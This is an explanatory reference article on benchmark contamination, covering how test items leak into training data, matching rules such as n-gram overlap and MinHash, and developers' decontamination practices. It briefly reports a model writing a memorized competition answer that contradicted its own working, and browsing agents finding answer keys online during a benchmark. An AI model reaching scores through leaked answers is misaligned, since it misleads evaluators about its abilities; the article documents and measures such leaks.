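# When does a test item count as already seen in training data?

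## What a contamination audit decides

Benchmark contamination occurs when a language model's training data contains questions later used to test it, or text close enough to those questions to count as the same. A language model is a program that learns to continue text by processing enormous amounts of it. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. GSM8K, one of the best-known benchmarks, consists of school arithmetic word problems. In one of them, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes four into muffins for friends and sells the rest at the market for $2 each. The question is how much she makes per day, and the answer is (16 − 3 − 4) × $2 = $18.

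A model's answers to benchmark questions matter only as a sample of how it handles similar problems. A model that gets most of GSM8K right should get most problems of that sort right, including ones nobody has written yet, but this inference holds only if the questions were new to the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that benchmark authors intend their questions for evaluation only. They commonly publish one set and keep another private.

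Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare the problem to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other after a look at the answer key. The marks alone cannot separate them. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) writes the resulting inflation as an inequality between two models:

Perf(f_con, D_test) > Perf(f_clean, D_test)

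D_test is the benchmark, f_con is the contaminated model, and f_clean is a model whose training data held nothing that contaminates the benchmark. For a large commercial model, f_clean usually doesn't exist, because the developer would have to pay for a second training run to get it. So people look for exposure to test items instead of measuring the gap between the two models' performance on D_test. A contamination audit checks which test items, if any, a model was exposed to in training.

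Sometimes a model's answer is evidence that it saw the question in training. One question from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator of a probability written in lowest terms. Claude Opus 4.5 calculated the probability as 27,903/32,768, which would make the answer 60,671, but it then wrote 237, the correct answer. Anthropic published the exchange in the model's system card (the report that accompanies a release) and took this as a sign of memorization. Its staff found reworded AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers still in the training data.

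### How test questions get into training data

A test question can appear in any stage of a model's training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across a vast amount of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning continues on a smaller, chosen set, typically questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards the better attempts. This favors tasks with checkable answers, which benchmarks also use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a typical mixture of public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, meaning text that other models wrote.

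A benchmark can leak into training data without anyone cheating. Web crawlers copy the public repositories that hold benchmark files, bloggers and teachers post worked solutions, and fine-tuning sets pick up questions in the benchmark's style. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists these routes and a fourth, deliberate inclusion to climb a leaderboard. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) expects contamination even where developers act in good faith. Restricting access is only a partial safeguard. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that a gated benchmark can still leak indirectly, for instance when one model learns from another's output.

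Two cases show leaks after pretraining. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, examined CodeAlpaca, a fine-tuning set of 20,000 examples that an OpenAI model generated. They found rewordings of 21 of the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the reinforcement learning data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish everything it trained on. At least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark the Olmo team reports, were there word for word. (The team has since fixed this.)

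The training stage at which exposure occurs also affects how much of its effect lasts. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) reports that early contamination produces a sharp jump in scores that fades as training continues, while late contamination leaves a larger gap in scores at the end. An audit that covers only the pretraining data can therefore miss the exposure that most affects the final scores.

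### Answers found during the test

Many models now search the web while they answer, so they can find the answer key online during a test. This is a different problem from having seen the question in training. The BrowseComp benchmark, for example, has 1,266 questions that a model must answer by browsing. On March 6, 2026, Anthropic corrected the BrowseComp scores in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 because an improved detection pipeline had found more "unintended solutions". The pipeline flagged 11 such answers in the setup where one copy of the model directs several others. Anthropic extended its blocklist and reran those questions with the leaks removed. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

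Anthropic was harsher with the single-agent setup, marking three newly flagged answers wrong without a re-run, which lowered that score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Treating the 11 answers the same way would have meant a drop of about 0.87 points instead of 0.24.

The re-run was possible because the leak was on a page outside the model, and with that page blocked, the model has to work the question out. There is no equivalent way to remove a question that the model saw in pretraining.

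The BrowseComp correction is small, but the effect can be larger elsewhere. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate that leaks inflated scores by up to 4% on a set of biology and chemistry questions. They compare questions where a leak occurred with questions where it did not, and assume the two groups are equally hard. In MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, web searches turned up the answers to nearly a quarter of the items. Angulo and colleagues argue that this kind of leak is specific to one run of one model, so nobody can certify a benchmark against it in advance. The remedies they give are isolation and a review of the transcripts. Cleaning the training data does not prevent this kind of leak. The rest of this reference concerns exposure in training.

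### Three jobs that need a matching rule

A matching rule is the stated condition under which a training text and a test item count as the same. People need one for three jobs, and they do not all have access to the same material.

The first is decontamination, or cleaning the data before training. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed documents that contained five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. Training documents rarely contain the whole text of longer evaluations, so Anthropic also removed any document whose 20-grams (runs of 20 consecutive tokens, the word fragments a model reads) overlapped by more than 40% with an evaluation's. Finally, it removed anything containing a canary string, a unique code that benchmark authors put in their files so that developers can find and remove them. None of these filters removed the reworded AIME questions.

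Once the model is trained, the developer flags the test items that the model probably saw and scores it again on the rest, the clean subset. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic did this indirectly for SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from real software repairs. A model judge compared each repair that a model wrote with the official one and estimated the probability of memorization. The judge was told to ignore any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway. At a setting that discarded 8–15% of the problems, Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points.

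The same card shows that finding exposure does not settle whether a score is inflated. CharXiv is a benchmark about reading charts from scientific papers, and most of its question-and-answer pairs turned up in the training data. Anthropic's staff altered 100 of the questions so that the answers changed. The model did better on the altered questions than on the originals, so they kept the score. That is reasonable, though the higher score also suggests that the altered questions were a little easier, which could hide a small effect of memory. For MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions with images, they could not write enough equivalent variants and left the result out of the card.

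Audits are hardest for outsiders, who can question the model but cannot search its training data. One method gives the model the opening of a test question and checks whether it produces the rest. Yang and colleagues note that a model may complete a question it never saw, and that a model trained on a reworded version will not complete the original. Another method checks whether the model can reproduce a benchmark's canary string. The LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce the string from BIG-bench, an older collection of tasks. This proves that both models saw some text containing the string, but not necessarily a test question, since people also paste the string into blog posts about evaluation. Angulo and colleagues argue that outside probing cannot verify that a closed model's training data has no overlap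 with the test, and that the truthful entry in a report is often "unknown".

### What might count as having seen Janet's ducks

Suppose an auditor does have the data and goes looking for the duck question. Any of these might turn up.

| Training text | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | The GSM8K question word for word, perhaps with its answer |
| Other number format | The same question with "sixteen" in place of 16 |
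| Paraphrase | "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day", and so on to the end |
| Chinese translation | 珍妮特的鸭子每天下16个蛋 ("Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day"), and so on |
| New numbers | The ducks lay 20 eggs, Janet eats five, bakes six and sells the rest at $3 (answer: $27) |
| New story | A potter fires 16 mugs, keeps three, gives four away and sells the rest at $2 (answer: $18) |
| Lesson | A textbook page on subtracting what you used and multiplying what is left by the price |

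People disagree about the rows between the verbatim copy and the lesson. Everyone counts the verbatim copy as contamination, but hardly anyone would count the lesson, because then every model that had read a school textbook would be contaminated and the term would be useless.

The paraphrase comes from Yang and colleagues, who generated it to evade a check for ten consecutive matching words. They count rewordings and translations as contamination because training on them distorts scores. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's score on GSM8K rose from 28.7% to 95.3% after fine-tuning on reworded test questions. Yang and colleagues are less sure about problems that differ only in their numbers, and they leave that question to the field.

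*When Benchmarks Leak* uses a much broader definition. Its widest category covers any training data from roughly the same distribution as the test, such as the other half of the same benchmark after a random split. The potter problem could well count under that definition, and so could thousands of problems that don't involve leftovers.

Cheng and colleagues give the simplest definition in the literature, which is that contamination occurs when D_train ∩ D_test ≠ ∅, that is, when the training and test sets share at least one element. Applying it requires first deciding when two elements are equal. Read literally, the formula covers only the first row of the table.

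### False positives and false negatives

Once an auditor has fixed a rule, they can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an item they flag although no training text matches it under the rule, and a false negative is an item they pass although some training text does. Whether a decision is an error therefore depends on the rule. Passing over the Chinese version of the ducks item is a false negative if texts with the same meaning count as matches, but it is correct if only verbatim copies count.

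String matching produces both false negatives and false positives. The ten-word check misses the paraphrase in the table. Yang and colleagues show a false positive with two different abstract algebra questions, one about groups of order p² and the other about groups of order 42. The questions match because both end with the same four options ("True, True", "False, False" and so on).

The effect of an error depends on what the audit is for. When it is used to clean training data, a false positive removes usable text, and a false negative leaves the test question in. When it is used to flag test items, false positives shrink the clean subset, while false negatives leave already-seen items in it and make the re-scored result look more trustworthy than it is. When an outsider runs the audit, a false positive means accusing a developer who did nothing wrong.

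Errors also accumulate, because an item counts as contaminated if any one of its candidate texts is judged a match. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of non-matching pairs and its mistakes are independent, about 63% of clean items with 100 candidates each will pick up at least one false match. Spiesberger and colleagues used a model judge on up to 100 candidates per item from each training dataset, and on a hand-labeled sample it wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. They therefore had a stronger model check the flagged pairs. The first judge also missed 30.4% of one looser class of match in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. The researchers cite such misses when they call their prevalence figures lower bounds. But false matches inflate those figures, so their accuracy depends heavily on the second check.

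Their results on Olmo 3 show how much an audit's findings can depend on its matching rule. The Olmo team had cleaned its data with industry-standard methods. Spiesberger and colleagues then searched all the data from the later training stages and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, using a broader rule that counts a training text as a match if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. They found at least one match for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems and for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. When they ran the Olmo team's cleaning procedure on the matching pairs they had confirmed, it removed 5.83% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.10% of the MBPP pairs.

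One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Its match in the training data is an ordinary, documented function that does the same thing, and any large collection of Python code will contain many like it. A developer could call MBPP almost free of contamination in Olmo 3's data and a critic could call it 100% contaminated, both by correctly applying their own rules to the same files.

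## What kind of relation "already seen" is

A matching rule takes a training text x and a test item t and returns yes or no. An audit flags every item for which at least one training text gives a yes:

flagged = {t ∈ D_test : R(x, t) holds for some x ∈ D_train}

R stands for the rule for counting a test item as already seen. The textbook definition of contamination, that the training and test sets share an element, is the special case where R means "is identical to".

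Identity is an equivalence relation, meaning it is reflexive (everything is related to itself), symmetric (if a is related to b, then b is related to a) and transitive (if a is related to b and b to c, then a is related to c). A relation with all three properties sorts things into separate classes, as "born in the same year" does with people. If "already seen" were such a relation, audits would take little computation, because an auditor could compute one label per text and look up whether any training text has the test item's label. Broder starts this way in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, using a program that reduces each document to a standard sequence of words, so that copies differing only in punctuation or capitals become identical. Most rules for catching more than identical copies lack at least one of the three properties.

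### Small rewordings add up

Reflexivity nearly always holds, though a rule that requires 13 consecutive words in common can't match a ten-word question even to itself. Transitivity fails for almost any rule that counts two texts as the same when their similarity passes a threshold.

Broder measures the similarity of two documents by their resemblance, the share of all their distinct n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that occur in both:

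r(A, B) = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A) ∪ S(B)|

S(A) is the set of n-grams in A. Suppose n is 1, so the rule compares single words, and two texts match at 70% or more. Someone then rewords the start of the duck problem one word at a time.

| Version | Resemblance to the line above | Resemblance to the first line |
|---|---|---|
| Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day | – | 100% |
| Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs every day | 75% | 75% |
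| Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs every day | 75% | 56% |
| Janet's birds produce 16 eggs every day | 75% | 40% |
| Janet's birds produce sixteen eggs every day | 75% | 27% |

Each line matches the next, but the first and last are far from matching. Broder notes that the distance 1 − r, where r is resemblance, obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between the ends of a chain is at most the sum of the distances between neighbors. If neighbors have a resemblance of 75%, the ends have a resemblance of at least 50% after two steps and at least 25% after three, but the lower bound falls to zero after four.

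An auditor could make the rule transitive by putting all texts connected by a chain into one class, but a long enough chain of small edits would connect the duck problem to nearly any other word problem. An audit doesn't need chains, because it compares each training text directly with the test item. Transitivity matters more to someone sorting a whole corpus into groups of near-copies, as Broder did with over 30 million web pages.

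### Covering runs one way

A training problem subsumes a test item when solving the training problem also solves the test item, but not the reverse. For example, a program that sorts a list of any length will also sort five numbers, but a program that sorts exactly five numbers with a fixed series of comparisons can't sort six.

The broad rule that Spiesberger and colleagues applied to Olmo 3's data depends on the direction of the relation. Their model judge labels a pair "subset" when the test item is a special case of the training task, which counts as a duplicate. It labels a pair "superset" when the training task covers only part of the test item, which does not count. They call a match under this rule a semantic duplicate if its wording is far from the test item's. The two directions are easy to confuse in practice. The judge's instructions for competition problems also list "one is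 a special case of the other" as a sign of a related pair, in either direction. On a hand-labeled sample of these problems, the judge labeled 8.7% of the subset pairs as supersets.

Nvidia draws a similar distinction in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), its report on two open models, which includes the instructions for a model judge that looks for benchmark leaks in training data. The label "answer leakage" is for training problems whose solution yields the benchmark's answer, for instance because the benchmark question is a special case of the training problem or a key step in it. This relation is one-way. Another label, "method leakage", is for pairs that share a method and differ only in surface details or numbers, and this relation is symmetric. The judge also rates each pair from 0 (harmless to keep) to 4 (must be removed), so the relation comes in degrees.

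Even the search for verbatim copies is one-way, because a leaked question usually sits inside a longer text. Broder has a second measure for this, the containment of A in B:

c(A, B) = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A)|

Suppose a 2,000-word blog post quotes a 50-word test question in full, and an auditor compares the two using runs of five words. If no run repeats, the question has 46 runs and the post has 1,996. The containment of the question in the post is 100%, because the post includes all 46 runs. Their resemblance is only 46/1,996, or about 2%, so an auditor who used resemblance would miss the leak.

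So audits need a one-way relation, from the training text to the test item. A two-way rule would also wrongly flag the test item "sort any list" because of a training exercise on sorting five numbers, although the exercise leaves most of the work undone. Equivalence relations are still useful within a one-way rule, for example to ignore differences in formatting.

### The question, the answer or both

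A test item has a question and an answer, and a training text may contain only one of them. Cheng and colleagues distinguish "text contamination", where the training data contains the question, from "text-label contamination", where it also contains the answer.

An early study, *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020), shows how much depends on this choice. It examined three sets of factual questions, each with an official training part and test part. Researchers at the time usually fine-tuned a model on the training part and scored it on the test part. A test item has answer overlap if some training item shares an accepted answer with it, and question overlap if some training question is a paraphrase of it and has the same answer.

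| Share of test items with | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer overlap | 63.6% | 71.7% | 57.9% |
| Question overlap | 32.5% | 33.6% | 27.5% |

A program can find shared answers, but Lewis and colleagues didn't trust one to find paraphrases, so three expert annotators checked 1,000 test items per dataset, with up to 50 training questions for each. A test for identical questions would have found none shared between the training and test sets of any dataset, yet in a sample of 100 overlapping pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two.

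The models did far better on the repeated questions. On Natural Questions, a version of the language model BART that answered from memory got 67.6% of the items with question overlap right. It got 10.2% where only the answer had appeared in training and 0.8% where neither had. A program that copied the answer of the most similar training question scored 26.7% overall, slightly ahead of BART's 26.5%. Exposure may not explain the whole gap, since Lewis and colleagues expected common answers, such as countries, to be rarer among the items with no overlap. These results come from small models trained directly on the datasets, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect is in a current model.

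Answer overlap is too broad to serve as a matching rule. For the duck problem, any worked example whose answer is 18 would match. The shared answers in the study include "8", "India" and "2011". Answer overlap also depends on how many spellings and aliases a dataset accepts. TriviaQA accepts 13.7 per question on average, compared with 1.2 for Natural Questions.

Question overlap is better, but it relies on judging what counts as a paraphrase, and that judgment drifts just as resemblance does. The annotators accepted "when did the mets win the pennant?" as a duplicate of a question about the team's last World Series win. A pennant is a league title that qualifies a team for the World Series. The Mets won the pennant in 2015 but lost the Series, so the two questions have different answers.

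A better rule is to count a test item as already seen if the training text links the question to its answer. A question without its answer reveals little about that answer in pretraining, but it should count as seen in reinforcement learning, because the scoring procedure signals when the model has answered correctly.

The purpose of the benchmark also matters. Angulo and colleagues say that prior access becomes contamination only when it lets a system reach the score by means other than the claimed capability. One TriviaQA item asks in which James Bond film Jane Seymour plays Solitaire. If the benchmark tests general knowledge, a model that read about *Live and Let Die* in an encyclopedia is using the knowledge being tested, while a model that memorized the quiz question is not.

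### Text, content or effect

Definitions of contamination also differ on whether a training text contaminates a test item by sharing its wording, sharing its content, or changing how the model answers it. Four awkward cases show how these criteria differ.

| Case | Shared text | Shared content | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An encrypted copy that no model can read | No match | No match, if only content the model can extract counts | None |
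| A copy seen once and forgotten | Match | Match | None |
| The answer without the question | Depends on which part the rule compares | Match if the text shows which item it answers | Depends on whether the model makes the connection |
| A forum thread that discusses the item without quoting it | No match | Match if it gives the solution away | Depends on what the model learned from it |

The best argument for shared text is that anyone can check it. Two auditors who apply the same rule to the same files will get the same list, and they can settle a dispute by pointing to a passage. The weakness is that wording is only a stand-in for what the model could learn. A forum post might read, "The duck one got me. Take off the three for breakfast and the four for baking, so nine eggs, $18." It shares no long run of words with the question, yet it reveals the working and the answer. Because the text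 rule looks only at characters, it correctly excludes the encrypted copy but wrongly excludes this post too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accordingly recommends reporting "no contamination detected" as a result limited by the method and access behind it, not as evidence of a clean corpus.

A content rule handles the thread and the translation correctly, and it comes closest to answering what people want to know: whether the training data revealed the answer. Song, An and colleagues (2026) take a very broad view in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*. They ask whether a model has been exposed to information "sufficient to point toward the correct answer", including solution fragments and discussion records. *Measuring what Matters* also warns about memorized partial answers, which would cover a stray answer key.

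Content alone doesn't set a clear boundary, because the textbook lesson on subtraction also points toward the answer. Angulo and colleagues propose drawing the line by asking whether holding the benchmark out would have prevented the exposure. The forum thread would not exist without the benchmark, but the textbook would. Published medical case reports would also exist without a private benchmark that someone later wrote from them, and Angulo and colleagues put such source material in a separate category.

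This works well for leaks but badly for coincidental matches. The ordinary list-flattening function that matches an MBPP problem would be in the training data whether or not MBPP existed, yet it still gives the model a full solution. Angulo and colleagues treat this kind of match as familiarity with a pattern, separate from exposure to the item. They say their boundary rules are untested.

The third ground ignores where the information came from. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, define contamination as performance on a benchmark that is artificially high and does not generalize. They argue that web-scale training data contains examples of almost any task, so a definition based on inclusion has a blurry threshold. Inclusion also leaves out a developer who trains many versions of a model and publishes the one with the best benchmark score. That inflates the score without any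 leaked text. Their definition compares a model's score on the benchmark D with its score on a similar reference benchmark. Model M is contaminated by more than δ if

S_D(M) − H(S_ref(M)) > δ

S_D is the model's score on the original benchmark, D, and S_ref is its score on the reference benchmark. H corrects for difficulty by finding the model's rank among a set of reference models on the reference benchmark, then taking the score at the same rank on D. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, so its predicted score on D is 37%. It scores 72% on D, so the excess is 35 percentage points.

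This ground works best for a copy that the model has forgotten. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites work by Magar and Schwartz showing that a model can memorize a test item without using it to answer. But the verdict depends on which reference benchmark is used. Dekoninck and colleagues use reworded items, new items of the same kind, or a different benchmark for the same task. A model trained on paraphrases can pass the comparison with reworded items and fail the one with new items, so one still has to decide what counts as the same item. A different benchmark can also mislead. Microsoft's small Phi-2 model showed an excess of 39 points on GSM8K relative to MathQA, another set of math problems. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the format caused this, because MathQA as they ran it requires a single-token choice and leaves no room to reason.

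Their definition gives a verdict on a model and a benchmark, but not on a particular training text. For that, the natural question is whether the model would have failed without the text. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turn this into a formula:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S]

A is the training procedure, S is a random subset of the training data, and M measures how well the resulting model predicts the text x. The formula takes the average performance on x of models that trained on x and subtracts the average for models that didn't. Scoring the same models on a test item t instead gives the effect of x on t, which is the kind of one-way relation an audit needs.

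Estimating it takes a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models for each dataset they studied. *TRAP* (2026) points out that a single pair of models gives an unbiased but noisy estimate.

A more serious problem is that texts with many near-copies get low values, because removing one copy changes little. Suppose a test item appears 11 times in the data, any one copy is enough for a model to learn it, and each model trains on a random quarter of the texts, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Of the models that lack a given copy, only about 0.75^10, or 5.6%, also lack the other ten. The measured effect of that copy is therefore about 5.6% of the effect of having the item in the data at all, and items with the most copies would appear to be the least leaked. To avoid this, an auditor has to remove all the copies together, and finding them requires a rule based on text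 or content.

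## Exact strings and n-gram overlap

An auditor has to find all the copies of a test item before removing them together, and most developers find them by comparing strings. They break each test item into n-grams, search the training data for them, and act when they find enough matches. The method misses reworded questions, but it takes little enough compute to run on trillions of tokens, and anyone who has the data can repeat it.

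### From a benchmark to a flagged document

The program first normalizes the text, which means removing differences that don't affect the content. When OpenAI's researchers checked GPT-3's training data, they lowercased everything and removed punctuation, as Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues report in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024). *MixtureVitae* (2025), a report on an open training set, describes a process that also converts variant characters to a standard form and removes common words such as "the" and "of". A copy then still matches if it has "in a market" where the original has "at the market". But 13 of the remaining words can span 20 or more words of the original, so the program is more likely to miss a short excerpt.

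Normalizing removes differences in capitals, line breaks and stray spaces. It doesn't help when a web page puts extra words between the parts of a question, such as field names or "Question 3 of 10". Anthropic found that differences in formatting had let evaluation documents past its filters for Claude Opus 4.5. Heavier normalization can also create false matches. In program code, where punctuation carries much of the meaning, removing it makes "a + b" and "a − b" the same string.

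Next the program cuts each test item into n-grams. An item of L words has L − n + 1 of them, so the 52-word ducks question has 45 when n is 8 and 40 when n is 13. The program stores them in an inverted index, a lookup table from each n-gram to the test items that contain it. Benchmarks are small, so the table fits in memory while the program reads through the training data.

Developers disagree about what belongs in this index. Many benchmarks include a training part that anyone may use. The MixtureVitae team deleted from the index every 13-gram that also occurs in the training part, which prevents false matches on stock phrases. But this also removes much of any test question that nearly repeats a training question, and Lewis and colleagues found such repeats for roughly 30% of the test items they checked. The Olmo team instead removed text that matched any part of a benchmark, because it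 scores its models on the training parts of some benchmarks. For DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, this removed over 60,000 training examples.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes decon, the team's open-source scanning program. To save time, decon looks up only a sample of the n-grams in a training document, taken at regular intervals. If the sampled n-grams are eight tokens long and sit end to end, any copied run of 15 tokens must contain one. When a sampled n-gram is in the index, decon reads outward from it in both directions and records which n-grams of each candidate test item it finds. It stops checking an item after 11 misses, so a few edited words don't end the match.

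Finally, the program compares the result with a threshold. If the result counts as a match, a developer cleaning training data deletes text from that data, while a developer checking a finished model flags the test item. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes deleting the whole document and logging each deletion. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) used a tool called NeMo Curator, which removes the matching content, on its English source texts.

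### Matches on stock text

Most false positives come from stock text, which is common in benchmarks. Yang and colleagues found two group-theory questions that match only in their answer options in MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark of exam questions. Without punctuation, the options form a run of 12 words ("A True True B False False" and so on). A rule that requires 8 or 10 consecutive words therefore flags the pair, while the run is one word short for a rule that requires 13. A rule that requires 50 consecutive characters flags the pair if normalization keeps spaces and punctuation (59 characters), but not if it removes them (40 characters).

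A longer n avoids this error but misses more real copies. Most alternatives treat the parts of an item differently. The first version of decon mishandled DROP, whose short questions come with a long passage. The current version scores the question, answer and passage separately. It relies mainly on the question and uses the other two as supporting evidence when the question is short or edited. For multiple-choice items, it compares the full answers instead of the letters A to D. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on training-set design, removed MMLU overlaps only where both the question and one of its options appeared in the text. The paper also says that a general rule is hard to specify because formats vary and people disagree about what contamination is.

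decon also gives rare n-grams more weight than common ones. Its score is

O = Σ idf(x) over x ∈ U_t ∩ U_e, divided by Σ idf(y) over y ∈ U_e

U_t is the set of distinct n-grams in the matching stretch of the training document, and U_e is the set in the test item. The weight idf, or inverse document frequency, is larger for n-grams that occur in fewer documents. If all the weights were equal, O would be Broder's containment. Suppose five of a question's 20 n-grams come from a stock phrase and have a weight of 1 each, and the other 15 have a weight of 6 each. A training document that shares only the stock phrase has 25% of the question's n-grams, but its O is 5/95, or about 5%.

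The tool is also supposed to demand a closer match from short texts, which are more likely to match by accident. The formula printed in *Olmo 3* instead makes long texts harder to flag, because it leaves the score unchanged up to 20 tokens and then reduces it gradually, to 80% of its value at 50 tokens and beyond. The factor should probably multiply the score required to flag a text, not the text's own score.

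### MinHash and near-duplicate documents

Developers also use string matching to remove near-copies of whole documents from training data. The usual measure of how similar two documents are is Broder's resemblance, also known as Jaccard similarity. Calculating it for every pair is impossible with so many documents. After the Olmo team removed identical copies from its web data, 12.7 billion documents remained, which form about 8 × 10^19 pairs.

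MinHash estimates the similarity from a short summary of each document. A hash function turns every n-gram into a number that looks random but is always the same for that n-gram. For each document, the program keeps only the smallest number. Consider all the distinct n-grams in documents A and B together. Each is equally likely to have the smallest number of all, and A and B have the same minimum only if the n-gram with that number occurs in both. The probability is therefore the number of shared n-grams divided by the total:

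P(min h(A) = min h(B)) = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A) ∪ S(B)| = J(A, B)

Repeating this with many hash functions gives an estimate of J. To avoid comparing every pair of summaries, the Olmo team's program arranges the hash values in 26 bands of 11 and picks out pairs of documents that agree on a whole band. If the hashes are independent, a pair with similarity J has a J^11 chance of agreeing on a given band, so it becomes a candidate with probability

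1 − (1 − J^11)^26

| Jaccard similarity | Chance of becoming a candidate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3% |
| 0.6 | 9% |
| 0.7 | 41% |
| 0.8 | 90% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% |

The curve is steep around the team's target of 0.8, but pairs at 0.7 still often become candidates. The program also groups documents by chains of candidate pairs, so documents at opposite ends of a chain may have little in common. The team therefore ran a second check on each group, calculating the exact similarity of every pair in groups of fewer than 500 documents. It kept only the most recent version from each set of near-copies, which left 9.8 billion documents.

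Deduplication with MinHash reduces the number of times a leaked question repeats in the training data, but it is a poor way to find the leak. It compares whole documents, so it misses a question quoted inside a longer text. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed the decontamination methods in nine model releases, and none reported using MinHash to find leaked questions.

### The rules that developers publish

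The same survey found no consensus on n-gram length, with values ranging from 10 to 20. The table below lists some of the published rules. The entries for GPT-3, GPT-4, PaLM (a Google model) and Llama 2 (from Meta) follow the summary by Singh and colleagues, and the entry for DeepSeek-R1 follows the survey by Spiesberger and colleagues.

| Model | What has to match | How much of it |
|---|---|---|
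| GPT-3 (2020) | 8 to 13 consecutive words, depending on the benchmark | One run |
| PaLM (2022) | 8-grams | Over 70% of the item's n-grams |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 50 consecutive characters | One of three random excerpts from the item |
| Llama 2 (2023) | At least 10 tokens, with up to four mismatches | Cutoffs at 20% and 80% of the item's tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 10-grams | Not given in the survey |
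| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 20 consecutive tokens | Over 40% of the n-grams |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | n-grams, with up to 10 misses while the match grows | Weighted overlap above a tuned threshold |
| K2-Horizon (2026) | 8-token n-grams, by the same method | Weighted overlap of at least 0.85 |

Even specialists have trouble establishing what these rules are. Singh and colleagues give PaLM's n as 8 in their text and 13 in an appendix. Spiesberger and colleagues list 13-grams for Olmo 3, but *K2-Horizon* gives decon's default for questions as 5 tokens. The survey lists only exact matching for Llama 3. For Google's Gemini 2.5, it lists n-grams and some form of semantic matching, which Google mentions without naming a method.

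Two rules with the same n and threshold can still differ, because the percentage may refer to the test item or to the training document. *Infini-gram* (2024), which describes a language model built on n-gram counts, discarded a training document if at least 80% of the document's 13-grams were in the evaluation set. This removes a document copied almost whole from the evaluation data but keeps a long page that quotes one question. It was enough for the paper's purpose of keeping evaluation documents out of the model's reference data. The filter removed 0.08% of the documents in RedPajama, a large open corpus, but 2% of its GitHub documents.

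The 20-gram rule in the table was one of Anthropic's filters for Claude Opus 4.5. Another removed a page only if it contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs. After filtering, Anthropic searched the data by hand for descriptions and fragments of the benchmarks, and found little contamination for many of them, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

Recent releases often disclose less than this. Spiesberger and colleagues found that these releases either don't mention decontamination or point to an older report. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 still has a section on it. According to a summary, the card for Claude Mythos Preview also covers images, which Anthropic filters using perceptual hashes. These are short fingerprints that change little when someone resizes or recompresses a picture.

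The K2 Team scanned its training data for 208 benchmarks, using longer n-grams than decon's default so that a match needed more overlap. At most 0.026% of the documents in any dataset matched. The published removals cover 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents, and 84.6% of the matches are with MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. There were no matches with GPQA Diamond, a hard science benchmark, or with two competition sets from AIME 2025.

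A tiny share of documents can contain a whole benchmark. The team found 5,218 matches with GSM8K in just 966 documents. The GSM8K test set has 1,319 questions, so that is an average of almost four matches per question, though the matches may be concentrated on fewer questions. The team removed these documents, but it removed matching documents only for the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results. Anyone who tests a K2-Horizon model on another benchmark can't assume that the training data is free of that benchmark's questions.

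### The ducks question, reworded

None of these rules catches the published paraphrase of the ducks question. Yang and colleagues print both versions, and the longest runs of words they share, "muffins for her friends" and "at the farmers' market", are four words long. The longest shared run of characters is 25, half of the 50 that GPT-4's rule requires. Llama 2's rule allows mismatches, but only after an exact match of 10 tokens, which the two versions don't have.

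decon's default of 5 tokens comes closest. A tokenizer may split "farmers'" in two, which makes "at the farmers' market" five tokens long and could start a match. The match would go nowhere, because almost none of the question's other n-grams appear in the paraphrase. Even with runs of only four words, the two versions share 2 of the question's 48 distinct n-grams, or 4%.

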